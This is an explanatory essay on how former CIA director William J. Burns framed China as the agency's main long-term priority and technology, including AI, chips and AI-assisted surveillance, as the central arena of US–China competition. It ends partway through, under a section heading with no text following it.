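# William J. Burns on AI and Technology in US–China Competition

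## Why Burns ranked China as the CIA's main long-term challenge

William J. Burns, an American diplomat, directed the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from March 2021 to January 2025. In testimony, speeches, interviews and one long essay, he called China the agency's most important long-term priority and technology the main arena of the US–China rivalry. He is a different person from R. Nicholas Burns, who was US ambassador to China in the same years and spoke about China and technology in very similar terms.

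Burns took the Foreign Service exam in November 1979 and spent 33 years as a diplomat. At his confirmation hearing, published by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence as *Open Hearing* (2021), Senator Mark Warner described how Burns had served presidents of both parties as ambassador to Jordan and to Russia, then in the third- and second-ranking posts in the State Department. He was running the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, when President Biden nominated him. No career diplomat had led the CIA before. His expertise lay in Russia and the Middle East, but he had long thought about China. In *A World Transformed and the Role of Intelligence* (2023), a lecture at Ditchley in England, he recalled a memo he drafted for the incoming Clinton administration in 1992. In it, he warned that an authoritarian Russia or "an aggressively hostile China" could one day revive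 a global military threat.

### What a CIA director does

The CIA steals secrets abroad, analyses them for the president and other senior officials, and carries out covert operations when the president orders them. A separate official, the director of national intelligence, coordinates its work with that of the other US intelligence agencies. The director of the CIA does not make foreign policy. Four months into the job, Burns told NPR that his task was to inform policymakers, not to become one, and that he had asked colleagues in the White House Situation Room to kick him under the table if he strayed into policy.

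Burns gave many media interviews as CIA director, while his predecessor, Gina Haspel, gave none. He explained why in *The Role of Intelligence at a Transformational Moment* (2022), his first public speech as director, at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He said that with trust in institutions so low, an intelligence service in a democracy owes citizens an account of what it does and how it sets priorities. His successor, John Ratcliffe, took a narrower view of the office. In written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for John L. Ratcliffe*, he wrote that a CIA director does not generally decide which analysis reaches the public. Because of secrecy, Burns could rarely show the intelligence behind his public conclusions about China.

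The CIA's core work is human intelligence, which means getting secrets from people, usually foreigners its officers have recruited, rather than from intercepted signals or satellite images. Since a reorganisation in 2015, the agency has grouped much of its work into about a dozen mission centers. Each brings together analysts, officers who run sources and others from across the CIA to work on one region or issue.

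### The claim, and how its wording changed

Burns stated the ranking most precisely at Ditchley in July 2023. He said that no country but China combined a wish to remake the international order with a growing ability to do it, through its economy, diplomacy, armed forces and technology. The wording was the administration's as much as his, since Secretary of State Antony Blinken had used almost the same words in a speech on China in May 2022.

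Burns's ranking depends on a country having both the intent to remake the world and the power to do it. In Burns's view, Russia has the intent but lacks the power. At Ditchley he said that Russia's military weaknesses had been exposed, that its economy had suffered long-term damage, and that it was becoming China's junior partner. He still considered Russia dangerous, since declining powers "can be at least as disruptive as rising ones". He said China "increasingly" had the power, which describes a trend and does not mean that China could already remake the world. He told a student at Georgia Tech that China was not "ten feet tall".

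Burns mostly used figures to show China's growing power. At Georgia Tech, he said that China had been the top trading partner of 12 countries in 2001 and was now the top partner of 120, and that its economy had grown from $1 trillion at the start of the century to about $15 trillion. He added that China now led in fields such as AI, 5G and drones, and was trying to build up to 1,000 nuclear warheads.

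China's intent is harder to establish, and Burns's public case for it was thinner. At Georgia Tech he described largely regional aims. He said China wanted to bully its neighbours and replace the United States as the leading power in the Indo-Pacific, while working with other authoritarian states to weaken international rules. At Ditchley he went further and said that President Xi Jinping "seeks to rewrite" the international system. He cited growing repression at home, threats around Taiwan and the partnership with Vladimir Putin, but only the partnership reaches far beyond China's own region. Classified reporting may have given officials stronger evidence, but Burns's public argument supports the claim that China seeks primacy in Asia better than the claim that it plans to remake the whole international order.

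Burns had ranked China first since his confirmation. In his *Statement for the Record* (2021), submitted to the Senate that February, he named four priorities: China, technology, people and partnerships. He called an "adversarial, predatory Chinese leadership" the biggest geopolitical test and listed Russia among the "familiar threats", alongside terrorism, nuclear proliferation, North Korea and Iran. That summer he told NPR that China was the biggest geopolitical challenge facing the United States far into the 21st century.

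After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Burns began to rank immediate and long-term challenges separately. Seven weeks into the war, at Georgia Tech, he listed Russian aggression first, as the immediate threat, and China second, as the "longer-term problem" and the most important geopolitical challenge as far ahead as he could see. Later, at Ditchley, he called the war the "most immediate and acute" challenge and China the "most significant long-term priority". In *Spycraft and Statecraft* (2024), his essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote, as quoted by Business Insider, that Russia might pose the most immediate challenge but "China is the bigger long-term threat". By his exit interview with NPR (2025), he had dropped the superlatives and described China as one long-term priority and the revolution in technology as a second.

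Ranking challenges by their long-term importance is sensible, but it makes the claim hard to disprove, because a war in Europe or the Middle East never counts against a judgement about the long term. The test has to be how an agency uses its people and money while it is dealing with a war.

### Climate change, Ukraine and the limits of "foremost"

Burns probably did not mean that China was the greatest danger of any kind. When a student asked about climate change after the Georgia Tech speech, Burns replied that he would name it as "the single biggest existential threat" to American society and the international community. Less than an hour earlier, he had called China the CIA's greatest challenge. An answer to a friendly question carries less weight than a prepared text, but Burns made a similar point in his prepared speech at Ditchley the next year. He said that "we do not have the option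 of focusing on a single geopolitical pacing threat", and that shared dangers, climate change above all, posed an "equal threat" to international order and to people's lives.

The statements are consistent if "geopolitical" limits the ranking to rival states, which excludes climate change. Burns told the student that the CIA could study how a warming climate drives migration and unsettles governments, and how foreign leaders were approaching the problem. That work is useful, but espionage is needed more for learning the Chinese leadership's secret plans, because much of the knowledge about climate change is open science. China could therefore rank first for the CIA without being the greatest danger to Americans. Quoting Burns as calling China the greatest threat to the United States, with no qualifier, overstates what he said.

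Russia complicates this ranking more, because it is also a rival state and work on it draws on the same officers. NPR's 2022 story *At 75, the CIA is back where it started* described an agency once more countering the Kremlin. Burns's own schedule also suggested priorities other than China. By January 2025 he had visited Ukraine 14 times during the war, and he had spent much of his last year as director on hostage and ceasefire negotiations over Gaza. However, the organisation chart and the budget are better guides to what an agency of thousands is doing than its director's travel.

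### The 2021 reorganisation

In the spring of 2021 Burns ordered reviews of the agency's work on his four priorities, and on October 7 he announced the results. The CIA (2021) described four changes:

- a China Mission Center, to unify work on China across the agency;
- a Transnational and Technology Mission Center, covering new technologies, economic security, climate change and global health;
- the agency's first Chief Technology Officer, who would advise the director and draw up a long-term technology strategy;
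- a Technology Fellows program, to bring outside experts into the CIA for one to two years.

Burns had explained the reasoning behind a China center to NPR a few months earlier. He saw the competition as global, so an officer in Africa was also working on China, and headquarters needed a way to coordinate these efforts. He wanted to station China specialists around the world, as the State Department and the CIA had done with Soviet specialists during the Cold War. By April 2022, he reported a substantial increase in overseas positions focused on China.

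The China Mission Center opened in January 2022. Burns often pointed out that it was the CIA's only mission center devoted to a single country, which was partly because he had closed two others. CBS News reported in *CIA creates new mission centers focused on China and technology* that the agency already had centers for Iran and North Korea, both created under Mike Pompeo, director in the first Trump administration. Burns folded them back into regional centers for the Middle East and East Asia. China gained a center as two other adversaries lost theirs, which is a stronger signal of its rank than the new center alone would have been. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, told CBS News that Burns had made exactly the right moves. He thought the new technology center had more room to grow than the China center, because the agency had "a long way to go".

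The CIA also had a shortage of officers who spoke Mandarin, as Burns acknowledged to NPR in 2021. At Georgia Tech, he set a goal of doubling their number within a few years. When NPR asked him in January 2025 whether he had got them, he said the agency had "both hired and trained more". He gave no number, so his answer does not show whether the CIA met the target.

### The money

Burns said at Ditchley that "priorities aren't real unless budgets follow them," and that the CIA had more than doubled the percentage of its budget supporting work on China in two years. He repeated the figure in the *Foreign Affairs* essay. It refers to a share of the CIA's own budget, but some newspapers misreported it. The Washington Times (2024) wrote that the agency had "doubled its budget" to focus on China, and China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, described the figure as a share of the overall US budget.

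Burns later gave a larger figure, telling NPR in his exit interview that the CIA had tripled its budget for China and that China now took about 20 percent of all agency spending. The journalist Ken Klippenstein, in *CIA Director Dishes*, reported the same two figures and put the tripling within three years. If total spending stayed flat, China's share was just under 7 percent before the increase; if the total grew by a fifth, it was 8 percent. On either assumption, the CIA had been spending less than a tenth of its budget on China, which is little for a country that leaders of both parties were already calling the main rival.

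Outsiders cannot check any of this because the CIA's budget is secret. Burns chose to release proportions without the totals.

### Advocacy, effort and results

A director who names a top threat is also making a case for resources. Agencies compete for money and influence, and a large, lasting rival benefits an intelligence service, as the Soviet Union did. Chinese state media make this charge. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026) portrays the agency as a Cold War relic trying to show that it is not obsolete. Although the newspaper has its own reasons to say so, the incentive is real.

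Burns's ranking already had support from both parties in Congress. At his confirmation hearing, Marco Rubio, the committee's senior Republican, said that no challenge rivalled the Chinese Communist Party and that it might be the most significant threat in the nation's history. That was stronger than anything in Burns's own statement. The year before, the House Intelligence Committee had urged the agencies, in a bipartisan report, to shift resources towards China. This agreement makes it unlikely that Burns exaggerated the challenge from China to enlarge his agency, but it does not prove the ranking right, since people in Washington read the same intelligence and share many assumptions.

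The way the CIA funded its China Mission Center also counts in his favour. An opinion article in The Hill compared the center's growth with the surge in counterterrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but noted little evidence that Congress had raised the CIA's overall budget or staff this time. If that is right, most of the money and staff for the growth came from other CIA work. Taking money from existing programs makes enemies among colleagues, and a director who only wanted a bigger budget would have had little reason to do it.

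A harder objection is that a budget share measures effort. Burns listed a new center, more money and more Mandarin speakers, which are all inputs, and a secret service can seldom publish its results. The little evidence that exists is discouraging. In *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024), an article in the CIA's own journal, Jonah Victor noted the doubled budget but still described China as a "hard target", the trade's term for a country whose secrets are exceptionally difficult to get. China has been one since 1949, and information about it was becoming even harder to obtain. The money was not necessarily wasted, since the CIA may need to spend more on a harder target just to learn as much as before. But the increase alone doesn't show whether the CIA understood Beijing better in 2025 than in 2021.

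### The priority under Ratcliffe

John Ratcliffe, a former Republican congressman, had already clashed with career analysts over China as director of national intelligence at the end of the first Trump administration. In the autumn of 2020, he thought they were playing down Chinese interference in that year's US election. He told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he left their assessment unaltered and attached his dissent as an addendum. He also quoted an official reviewer who found the analysts hesitant to bring their work on China forward because they tended to disagree with the administration's policies. Politics can lead an assessment to understate the threat from China as well as overstate it.

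Ratcliffe's priorities were initially close to Burns's. In written answers in January 2025, he said that the CIA would have to focus resources on emerging technology such as AI, on China, and on rebuilding public confidence in the intelligence agencies. He added counternarcotics and counterterrorism in support of border security, which were not among Burns's four priorities. He did not list climate change. Burns, who met him during the handover, told NPR that Ratcliffe had been very focused on China and technology.

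By 2026 the agency was speaking more bluntly about China than it had under Burns. In September the deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the United States was conducting a broader range of espionage against China and that Chinese firms in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets. China's Ministry of Commerce expressed "grave concerns" and threatened to use the Counter-Espionage Law, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) noted that the remarks came shortly before a planned meeting of the two countries' leaders. Burns had already told the Georgia Tech audience that the CIA was studying civilian as well as military technologies, but openly naming companies was new, and Global Times cited the *New York Times* as calling such comments "rare". In December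 2026 Ratcliffe described advanced AI systems as "digital nuclear weapons" and said that technological competition with China would decide the global balance of power, as the Greek news site Enikos reported in *CIA* (2026).

Other demands have grown at the same time. The podcast One Decision discussed a CIA task force on Cuba, meant to let the agency move money, people and technical resources there quickly as President Trump put pressure on Havana. When Ratcliffe gave a rare long interview on December 5, 2026, the Associated Press story, which PBS News ran as *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026), led with the war in Ukraine and with Iran, followed by a warning of military action that he had personally delivered to Cuba's leaders. This is weak evidence of how the agency spends its time, since editors choose headlines for their news value. But Burns also had to balance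 China against other demands. A retrospective on the Biden administration's China policy from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which Burns once led, concluded that tools and resources mattered less than the difficulty of holding to a long-term strategy through elections, budget cycles and unavoidable crises. In their reported remarks, neither Ratcliffe nor Ellis gave a figure to compare with Burns's 20 percent. China has remained a declared priority since Burns left, but whether its share of the money has held up is not public.

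## What Burns meant by calling technology the main arena

On March 8, 2023, Burns and four other intelligence chiefs testified at the Senate's annual hearing on threats to the United States. Mark Warner, chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, asked each of them whether national security now had to include who dominates technologies that seem unrelated to it, such as AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and advanced energy. According to the committee's transcript, all five agreed. Burns added that the revolution in technology was "the main arena for competition with the People's Republic of China" and "the main determinant of our future as an intelligence service".

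The second claim, about the CIA, could be true even if the first, about the United States and China, were false. Cameras and data trails would force the CIA to change whether or not technology decided the contest between the two countries. Almost everything else in Burns's answer supported the claim about the CIA, including its new technology posts and mission center and its ties with companies and universities. The only item that directly related to the contest with China was the CIA's help for the Commerce Department office that carries out the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing in the United States.

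Burns did not explain at the hearing why technology outranked other arenas. Earlier that morning, Marco Rubio had named five areas of great-power competition (military, diplomatic, economic, technological and informational) without ranking them. At Georgia Tech a year earlier, Burns had also called technology "the main arena", and he came closer to giving a reason when he said that new civilian technologies were "remaking the power calculus among nation-states". This can be read to mean that technology comes first because it strengthens countries in the other areas. Better chips, for example, improve weapons, raise productivity and help governments spread or block information.

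In his Ditchley speech, four months after the hearing, Burns called technology "a main arena" and added that the rivals would need some shared rules for it. The change from "the" to "a" may mean nothing, but "a main arena" is easier to defend because the same speech also treated Taiwan, supply chains and the war in Ukraine as major parts of the competition.

Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made a fuller case for the claim about the CIA in a 2023 opinion article for the defence news site C4ISRNET. She argued that intelligence agencies once worked at the leading edge of technology, so they knew what was coming before anyone else. Private companies now do most of the inventing, and agencies built on secrecy find it hard to work with them. Harding agreed with Burns about the scale of the change but thought he had explained "the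 why, but not the how". The criticism is fair, because at Ditchley he listed new offices and programs without saying how the CIA would move inventions from company laboratories into regular use. In September 2026 Ellis, the deputy director, was still telling a conference that the agency needed a more technology-focused workforce to compete with China, MeriTalk reported.

### "Race" was other people's word

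Burns spoke of competition, which journalists often called a race. Reuters' *CIA future will be defined by US technology race with China* (2023) used the word in its headline and first sentence, but none of the remarks it quoted from Burns included it. DefenseScoop's *Emerging tech takes center stage at Senate Intelligence Committee hearing* (2023) quoted a line about China "racing to overtake the United States" just after Burns's testimony and attributed it only to "he", although the speaker was Warner. The headline of Global Government Forum's *‘We have to do it faster and better than they do’* (2023) applied a line from the Ditchley speech to competition in AI, but Burns had been talking about exploiting open-source information (publicly available material such as websites and foreign media).

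The phrase "infinite race" came from Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, at a forum of technology executives and officials in the spring of 2024. The Washington Times (2024) led its story with it. Mulchandani had asked his audience to stop using the word "race" because it implies an endpoint and a gold medal, and then said that this one would never stop. Burns's "arena" avoids the problem because an arena has no finish line. Without a finish line, any statement about who is ahead needs a date and a measure.

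### The argument at Ditchley

Burns said at Ditchley that leadership in technology had underpinned American prosperity and military strength, and had been critical to setting "rules, norms and standards" that protect American interests and values. He said China understood this "as well as anyone", so it was investing heavily in emerging technologies.

Few people would dispute the first premise, which is about the past. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, gave the military version at the 2023 hearing, saying that when he joined the army in 1984, the West "owned the technology" and went on to win the Cold War. However, this history does not show how much a lead in the next technology is worth. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit and still fell far behind economically.

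The premise about rules is easiest to see in telecommunications. Technical standards let equipment from different makers work together. A company whose patented methods become part of a standard can collect royalties from competitors and has a head start in selling compliant equipment. Warner told the hearing that China was "flooding the zone" in the bodies that write standards for 5G and later wireless networks. His example supports Burns only in part, because a country can also gain influence in these bodies without the best technology, by sending more delegates and proposals than anyone else.

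China's heavy investment is good evidence of what its leaders want, but Burns also needed to show that the money was producing results before concluding that China threatens American leadership. He gave no figures for either the spending or the results. His other remarks suggest that he thought the United States was still ahead. At Ditchley he rejected cutting economic ties with China and favoured "de-risking" (reducing dependence on China for critical goods), including "protecting our technological edge". At Georgia Tech he called himself an optimist about America's ability to compete in innovation.

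### What he said about each field

Burns's clearest statement about China's position in AI came at Georgia Tech in April 2022, when he said the country had become "a leader" in the field, which could still mean it was second. He said more about AI at Ditchley, but mainly about how fast it was improving. His two examples, neither of which concerned China, were new models outperforming people in graduate-level entrance exams and in assessments of how doctors deal with patients.

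Burns listed quantum computing in both speeches, next to machine learning and synthetic biology in one and between chips and AI in the other, but did not explain why it mattered. A quantum computer uses the behaviour of matter at very small scales to do certain calculations much faster than an ordinary computer. A large enough one could break much of the encryption that protects government and financial communications, so an intelligence agency has an interest in who builds one first.

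Other officials were more specific than Burns. In written testimony in April 2021, Berrier rated China "highly advanced" in quantum key distribution, a method of sharing encryption keys that reveals eavesdropping, and among the world leaders in AI and advanced robotics. Janes' *Chinese advancements in disruptive technologies threaten US technology superiority, says DIA chief* reported his view that China was already a "peer or near-peer" in many research areas. Berrier's testimony shows that Burns could have made similar judgements publicly without revealing secrets.

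The best published quantum computing chips from the United States and China were close as Burns's term ended. In December 2024, Google announced Willow, a chip with 105 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), and a team led by the University of Science and Technology of China described another 105-qubit chip later that month. Qubit counts are a crude measure because a useful machine also has to correct its own errors, and both results are now two years old.

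Burns used his strongest language about biotechnology. At Ditchley he said that no field showed more clearly how technology was outpacing governments' ability to control it. He said biotechnology could bring "extraordinary climate and health solutions", but that its misuse "could lead to catastrophe". He had told a student at Georgia Tech that progress in the field was becoming harder to track, and that it could threaten the security of whole societies as well as sharpen competition between states. These warnings were more about the technology's dangers than about China. The intelligence agencies' 2023 threat assessment linked biotechnology to China more directly. According to Reuters, it reported that China had gathered Americans' health and genomic data by hacking and by buying US companies.

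The case for treating biotechnology as a field of rivalry has grown stronger since then. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, warned that China was quickly becoming dominant and asked the US to spend at least $15 billion over five years. A commission that advises on biotechnology is likely to find it urgent, so its report is better evidence of concern in Washington than of which country leads.

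Burns hardly mentioned energy, the fourth field on Warner's list, when he spoke about technology. At Ditchley he treated it as a matter of dependence, using Russian gas as his example. Yet China's position was arguably clearest in energy. Senator Angus King, reading from the 2023 assessment, told the hearing that China made 80 percent of the world's solar panels and was on track to control 65 percent of the lithium-ion battery market.

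### Models, chips and computing capacity in 2026

Much better evidence on AI exists now than Burns offered in 2022 or 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into one index of what models can do. Using this index, it found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government testing center CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

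Other reports describe near parity. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These figures can be consistent with a lag of seven or eight months, because the percentage compares scores on a given day, while the lag measures how long Chinese developers take to reach a level American developers have already reached. When the best models all score close to the maximum on a test, even a long lag produces a small difference in scores. The lag is a better indicator of who leads in capability, but the percentage may matter more to a customer choosing between two products.

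The lag may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested it could reach nine months. Chinese companies had stayed close by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in other countries, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the US government and American AI companies acted against all three in November 2026. If he is right, some of the Chinese strength that Burns described in 2022 came to depend on access to American technology. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that China's advantage is its dozens of strong developers, compared with three American champions. Having many developers protects China if one company fails, but less so if chips run short, because a shortage affects them all.

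The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in models. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the data center contained. They estimated that it held about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the combined computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

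Cottier and Bye's 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2 if the figure for Colossus is exact. Horinger is clearly the smaller site, however, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

A comparison of two sites also leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about 12 times Horinger's capacity. National totals are therefore a better guide than any single data center. Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States had roughly seven times China's computing capacity. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack,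 2026) put the ratio at nine to one.

Chips are the main cause. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips each company makes by each chip's performance, and found that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. US export controls limit Huawei's access to advanced manufacturing and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Smuggling could not easily close the gap. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would have about as much as Nvidia but still produce only about 11 percent as much computing power, because Nvidia will by then get nine times as much from each gigabyte.

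China has the advantage in electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argued that its rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap in AI. For now, though, China has power for more AI chips than it can make or buy. Burns described China as a leader in AI and assumed that the United States had an edge, and both views have held up. He mentioned chips only in passing, but they now explain more of that edge than any other single factor.

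### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that rose furthest in past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, most widely through their economies. His argument challenges the assumption that leading in innovation makes a country powerful. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, used machine tools across many industries and became the larger power. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, which pulled ahead again as its businesses adopted computers.

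If Ding is right, Burns's list of fields in which China was a leader is a poor guide to China's future strength. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them, so counting its breakthroughs makes it look stronger than it is. Burns never defined "leadership", but his call for investment in industrial capacity suggests that he meant more than being first. Featherston (2026) takes this broader view explicitly in *Tech Edge*, a CSIS project, arguing that winning depends more on building at speed and scale than on any single breakthrough.

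The best reply to Ding is that AI makes inventing a technology and spreading its use harder to separate. The chips that train a new model can also run millions of copies of it, so a country with more computing power can both develop better AI and put more of it to work. Parrack argues that this advantage will grow as AI systems take over more jobs. But he concludes that the United States could slow down at the frontier without losing its edge, which comes from computing power rather than a few months' lead in research. His argument supports Burns's concern with technology, but it also supports Ding's view that being first matters less than it seems.

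Computing power also does not guarantee adoption. Companies still need workers who know how to use AI, and reasons to change how they operate. Chinese developers, short of the best chips, have concentrated on dozens of freely available models that DW (2026) called "good enough". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes their pursuit of goals other than the frontier to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy. China may therefore be trying to spread AI through its economy, which Ding thinks it does badly. If cheap Chinese models spread through factories and offices faster than better American ones, a seven-month lead would matter much less.

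Ding's theory is about economic growth over decades, but an intelligence agency also has to worry about technologies that one government can use alone. The first service with a code-breaking quantum computer would benefit long before any factory had one. The same is true of AI that can find and exploit software flaws. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026, was significantly weaker at such tasks than the newest frontier models. A lead of a few months can matter a great deal in this kind of work, so Burns's emphasis on leadership is more convincing for espionage and cyber operations than for the economy as a whole.

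## How Burns thought AI changes spying between the United States and China

Burns gave his most direct warning about AI and Chinese espionage in February 2021, before he took office. In written answers that the Senate published as *Additional Prehearing Questions for William J. Burns* (2021), he said that China was investing "considerable resources" in AI and machine learning to improve both its intelligence collection (getting other countries' secrets) and its counterintelligence (catching foreign spies and protecting its own secrets).

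In their question, the senators assumed that AI would help the CIA make up for China's larger number of intelligence officers. They asked Burns how he would keep the agencies' habit of putting security first from delaying new technology, and how he would turn pilot projects into working systems. He replied that the CIA had an AI strategy, was working closely with leading American companies, and would move faster under him. He didn't say how he would decide when speed was worth a security risk.

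Burns also didn't explain in that answer how AI would help Chinese spies or spy-catchers. He came closer in his speeches.

### A walk to class

At Georgia Tech in 2022, Burns asked his audience to imagine a student scrolling through Instagram on the way to class after the speech, while a traffic camera captures the student's face. He then asked them to imagine that the walker is a CIA officer in a foreign country, going to meet a source who is risking her life. If the foreign government catches them, both could go to prison or worse. The officer may need a phone to contact her, but the phone also records the officer's movements, and its data helps the government build a profile of its owner. There may also be close to a hundred cameras within a couple of blocks. Intelligence officers call this constant tracking "ubiquitous technical surveillance".

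In the example, Burns described the devices that gather data but did not mention AI, which connects that data. A hundred cameras record far more video than a security service has people to watch. Software that recognises faces and patterns can search all of it, match a face to a phone, and detect that two people keep appearing in the same places. Once the software links an officer to a source, the source is in as much danger as the officer.

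CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* describes how a security service could also work backwards, starting with one image of a suspected officer meeting a source and using AI to find where the officer had been over the previous ten years, and with whom. An officer who avoids notice at the time can still be identified years later. CSIS also quotes a senior CIA technology officer who said in 2018 that, in many places, local services no longer needed to follow the agency's officers to know where they were. The problem is therefore older than the current generation of AI, which makes it easier to exploit data that governments were already collecting.

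AI can also help an intelligence service gather secrets, by sorting more public and stolen data than people could read. At Georgia Tech, Burns said Beijing had hacked at least 150 American companies in the previous few years. A stolen database is of limited use until someone finds the few records that matter. Software can compare it with other databases to pick out people who may be spies or might agree to become sources.

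China was using stolen data against the CIA before Burns became director. Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* traced the campaign to about 2010, when Chinese officials discovered that the CIA had recruited sources throughout their government. Data theft and counterintelligence, the two activities in Burns's warning, support each other because a service can use records it steals abroad to find spies at home.

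### What the "profound transformation" was

At Ditchley in 2023, Burns said that the CIA was going through "the most profound transformation of espionage tradecraft since the Cold War". He was introducing a passage about smart cities, ubiquitous technical surveillance, and the danger to officers who meet sources in hostile countries, though readers often take the quotation as a statement about AI. He discussed AI by name three paragraphs later, when he described new opportunities for the CIA's analysts.

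Burns described surveillance as a threat to the officers who meet sources, and AI analysis as a help to the people at headquarters who interpret incoming intelligence. His passage on surveillance also involves AI, since he mentioned rivals mining big data to expose patterns in the CIA's activities. But he did not say that AI analysis was the biggest change in espionage since the Cold War.

Burns's answer to the surveillance problem was that the same technology "can also be made to work for us, and against our rivals". In *Foreign Affairs* the next January, he wrote that the CIA was "racing against its rivals" to put new technologies to use. He did not explain publicly how the CIA would turn camera networks and data-mining against other services, which a serving director could hardly have done. He was no more specific in his written answers in 2021, when he promised to adapt tradecraft, develop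 smarter technology, make better use of data and share solutions with allies.

### What Chinese services have built

The best public evidence about the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, comes from a 2023 New York Times investigation, also published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Chinese spy agency rising to challenge CIA*. The reporters obtained memos of meetings during the pandemic between the ministry's officers and Chinese technology contractors. The officers complained that the cameras in Beijing's embassy district did not meet their needs. They asked for an AI program that would instantly produce a dossier on every person of interest there, using data from licence plates, phones, contact lists and scores of cameras. They wanted it to analyse people's behaviour, help choose targets and reveal their networks and weaknesses.

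The memos are strong evidence of what the ministry wanted, but the evidence that it got the system is weaker because it comes from unnamed American officials and one other person who knew about the deal. The investigation also did not establish how well the system works. Still, the ministry's request closely matches Burns's warning. A dossier on an American officer is useful for counterintelligence if it exposes the officer's contacts, and for recruiting the officer if it reveals weaknesses.

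*New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) describes a police system that is even closer to the Georgia Tech example. A cybersecurity researcher who uses the name NetAskari found a demonstration version on the open web. The designers had made it for the police in Zhangjiakou, a host city of the 2022 Winter Olympics, and filled it with real records, including passport photos and private phone numbers for almost every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021. The system recorded which train seats people had used, collected photos from facial-recognition gates at ski resorts, and charted who appeared on camera with whom. It could also alert the police when certain journalists entered their area.

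This system shows that Chinese authorities were trying to combine the kinds of data Burns described, though it does not show what the Ministry of State Security can do, because it was a test version and belonged to the police. It also offers some support for his claim that surveillance technology can work against its owners. NetAskari found it surprisingly easy to get in, and a foreign intelligence service would learn a lot from a list of the people China watches.

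*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026), a paper from Vanderbilt University's Wicked Problems Lab, draws on documents leaked from Chinese companies. It argues that authoritarian governments spent years collecting more data than they could use, and that AI is now helping them use more of it. The lab uses its findings to advocate stricter American export controls, but its account of the problem matches the ministry's complaint about its cameras.

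The political scientist Minxin Pei regrets the widespread impression that the Chinese state relies mostly on cameras, facial recognition and AI to watch people. He points out that cameras are hard to miss and that researchers can often find purchasing records online, which helps explain why this side of surveillance gets so much attention. Informants and local police leave far less for outsiders to find. A CIA officer in China has to worry about both kinds of surveillance, and better software would not remove the danger from informants and police.

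Surveillance at home also gives China an advantage that Burns did not discuss. The Times reporters explained that the Ministry of State Security combines the foreign work of the CIA with the domestic work of the FBI. It operates in cities where the state can draw on cameras, phone records and train tickets, while the CIA has to get such data secretly when it works abroad. AI therefore helps a spy service most where its own government controls the data, which makes Burns's point that the technology can serve either side less reassuring for CIA officers in Beijing.

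But Chinese surveillance had not stopped American espionage by 2023. That year the ministry announced that it had caught Chinese citizens whom the CIA had recruited in Japan, Italy and at an American university. People briefed on US intelligence told the Times that at least some of the detainees had worked for the United States. They also said there was no evidence that the ministry had broken into the CIA's wider network, which the agency appeared to be rebuilding after China destroyed it more than a decade earlier.

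In all three cases the recruitment happened outside China, which fits Burns's decision to post more China specialists around the world. But other countries are becoming less safe for recruiting because, as CSIS notes, Chinese companies sell security systems globally. The cases are also three years old, so they are not evidence of how officers are coping with the AI of 2026.

### Secrets that need a human

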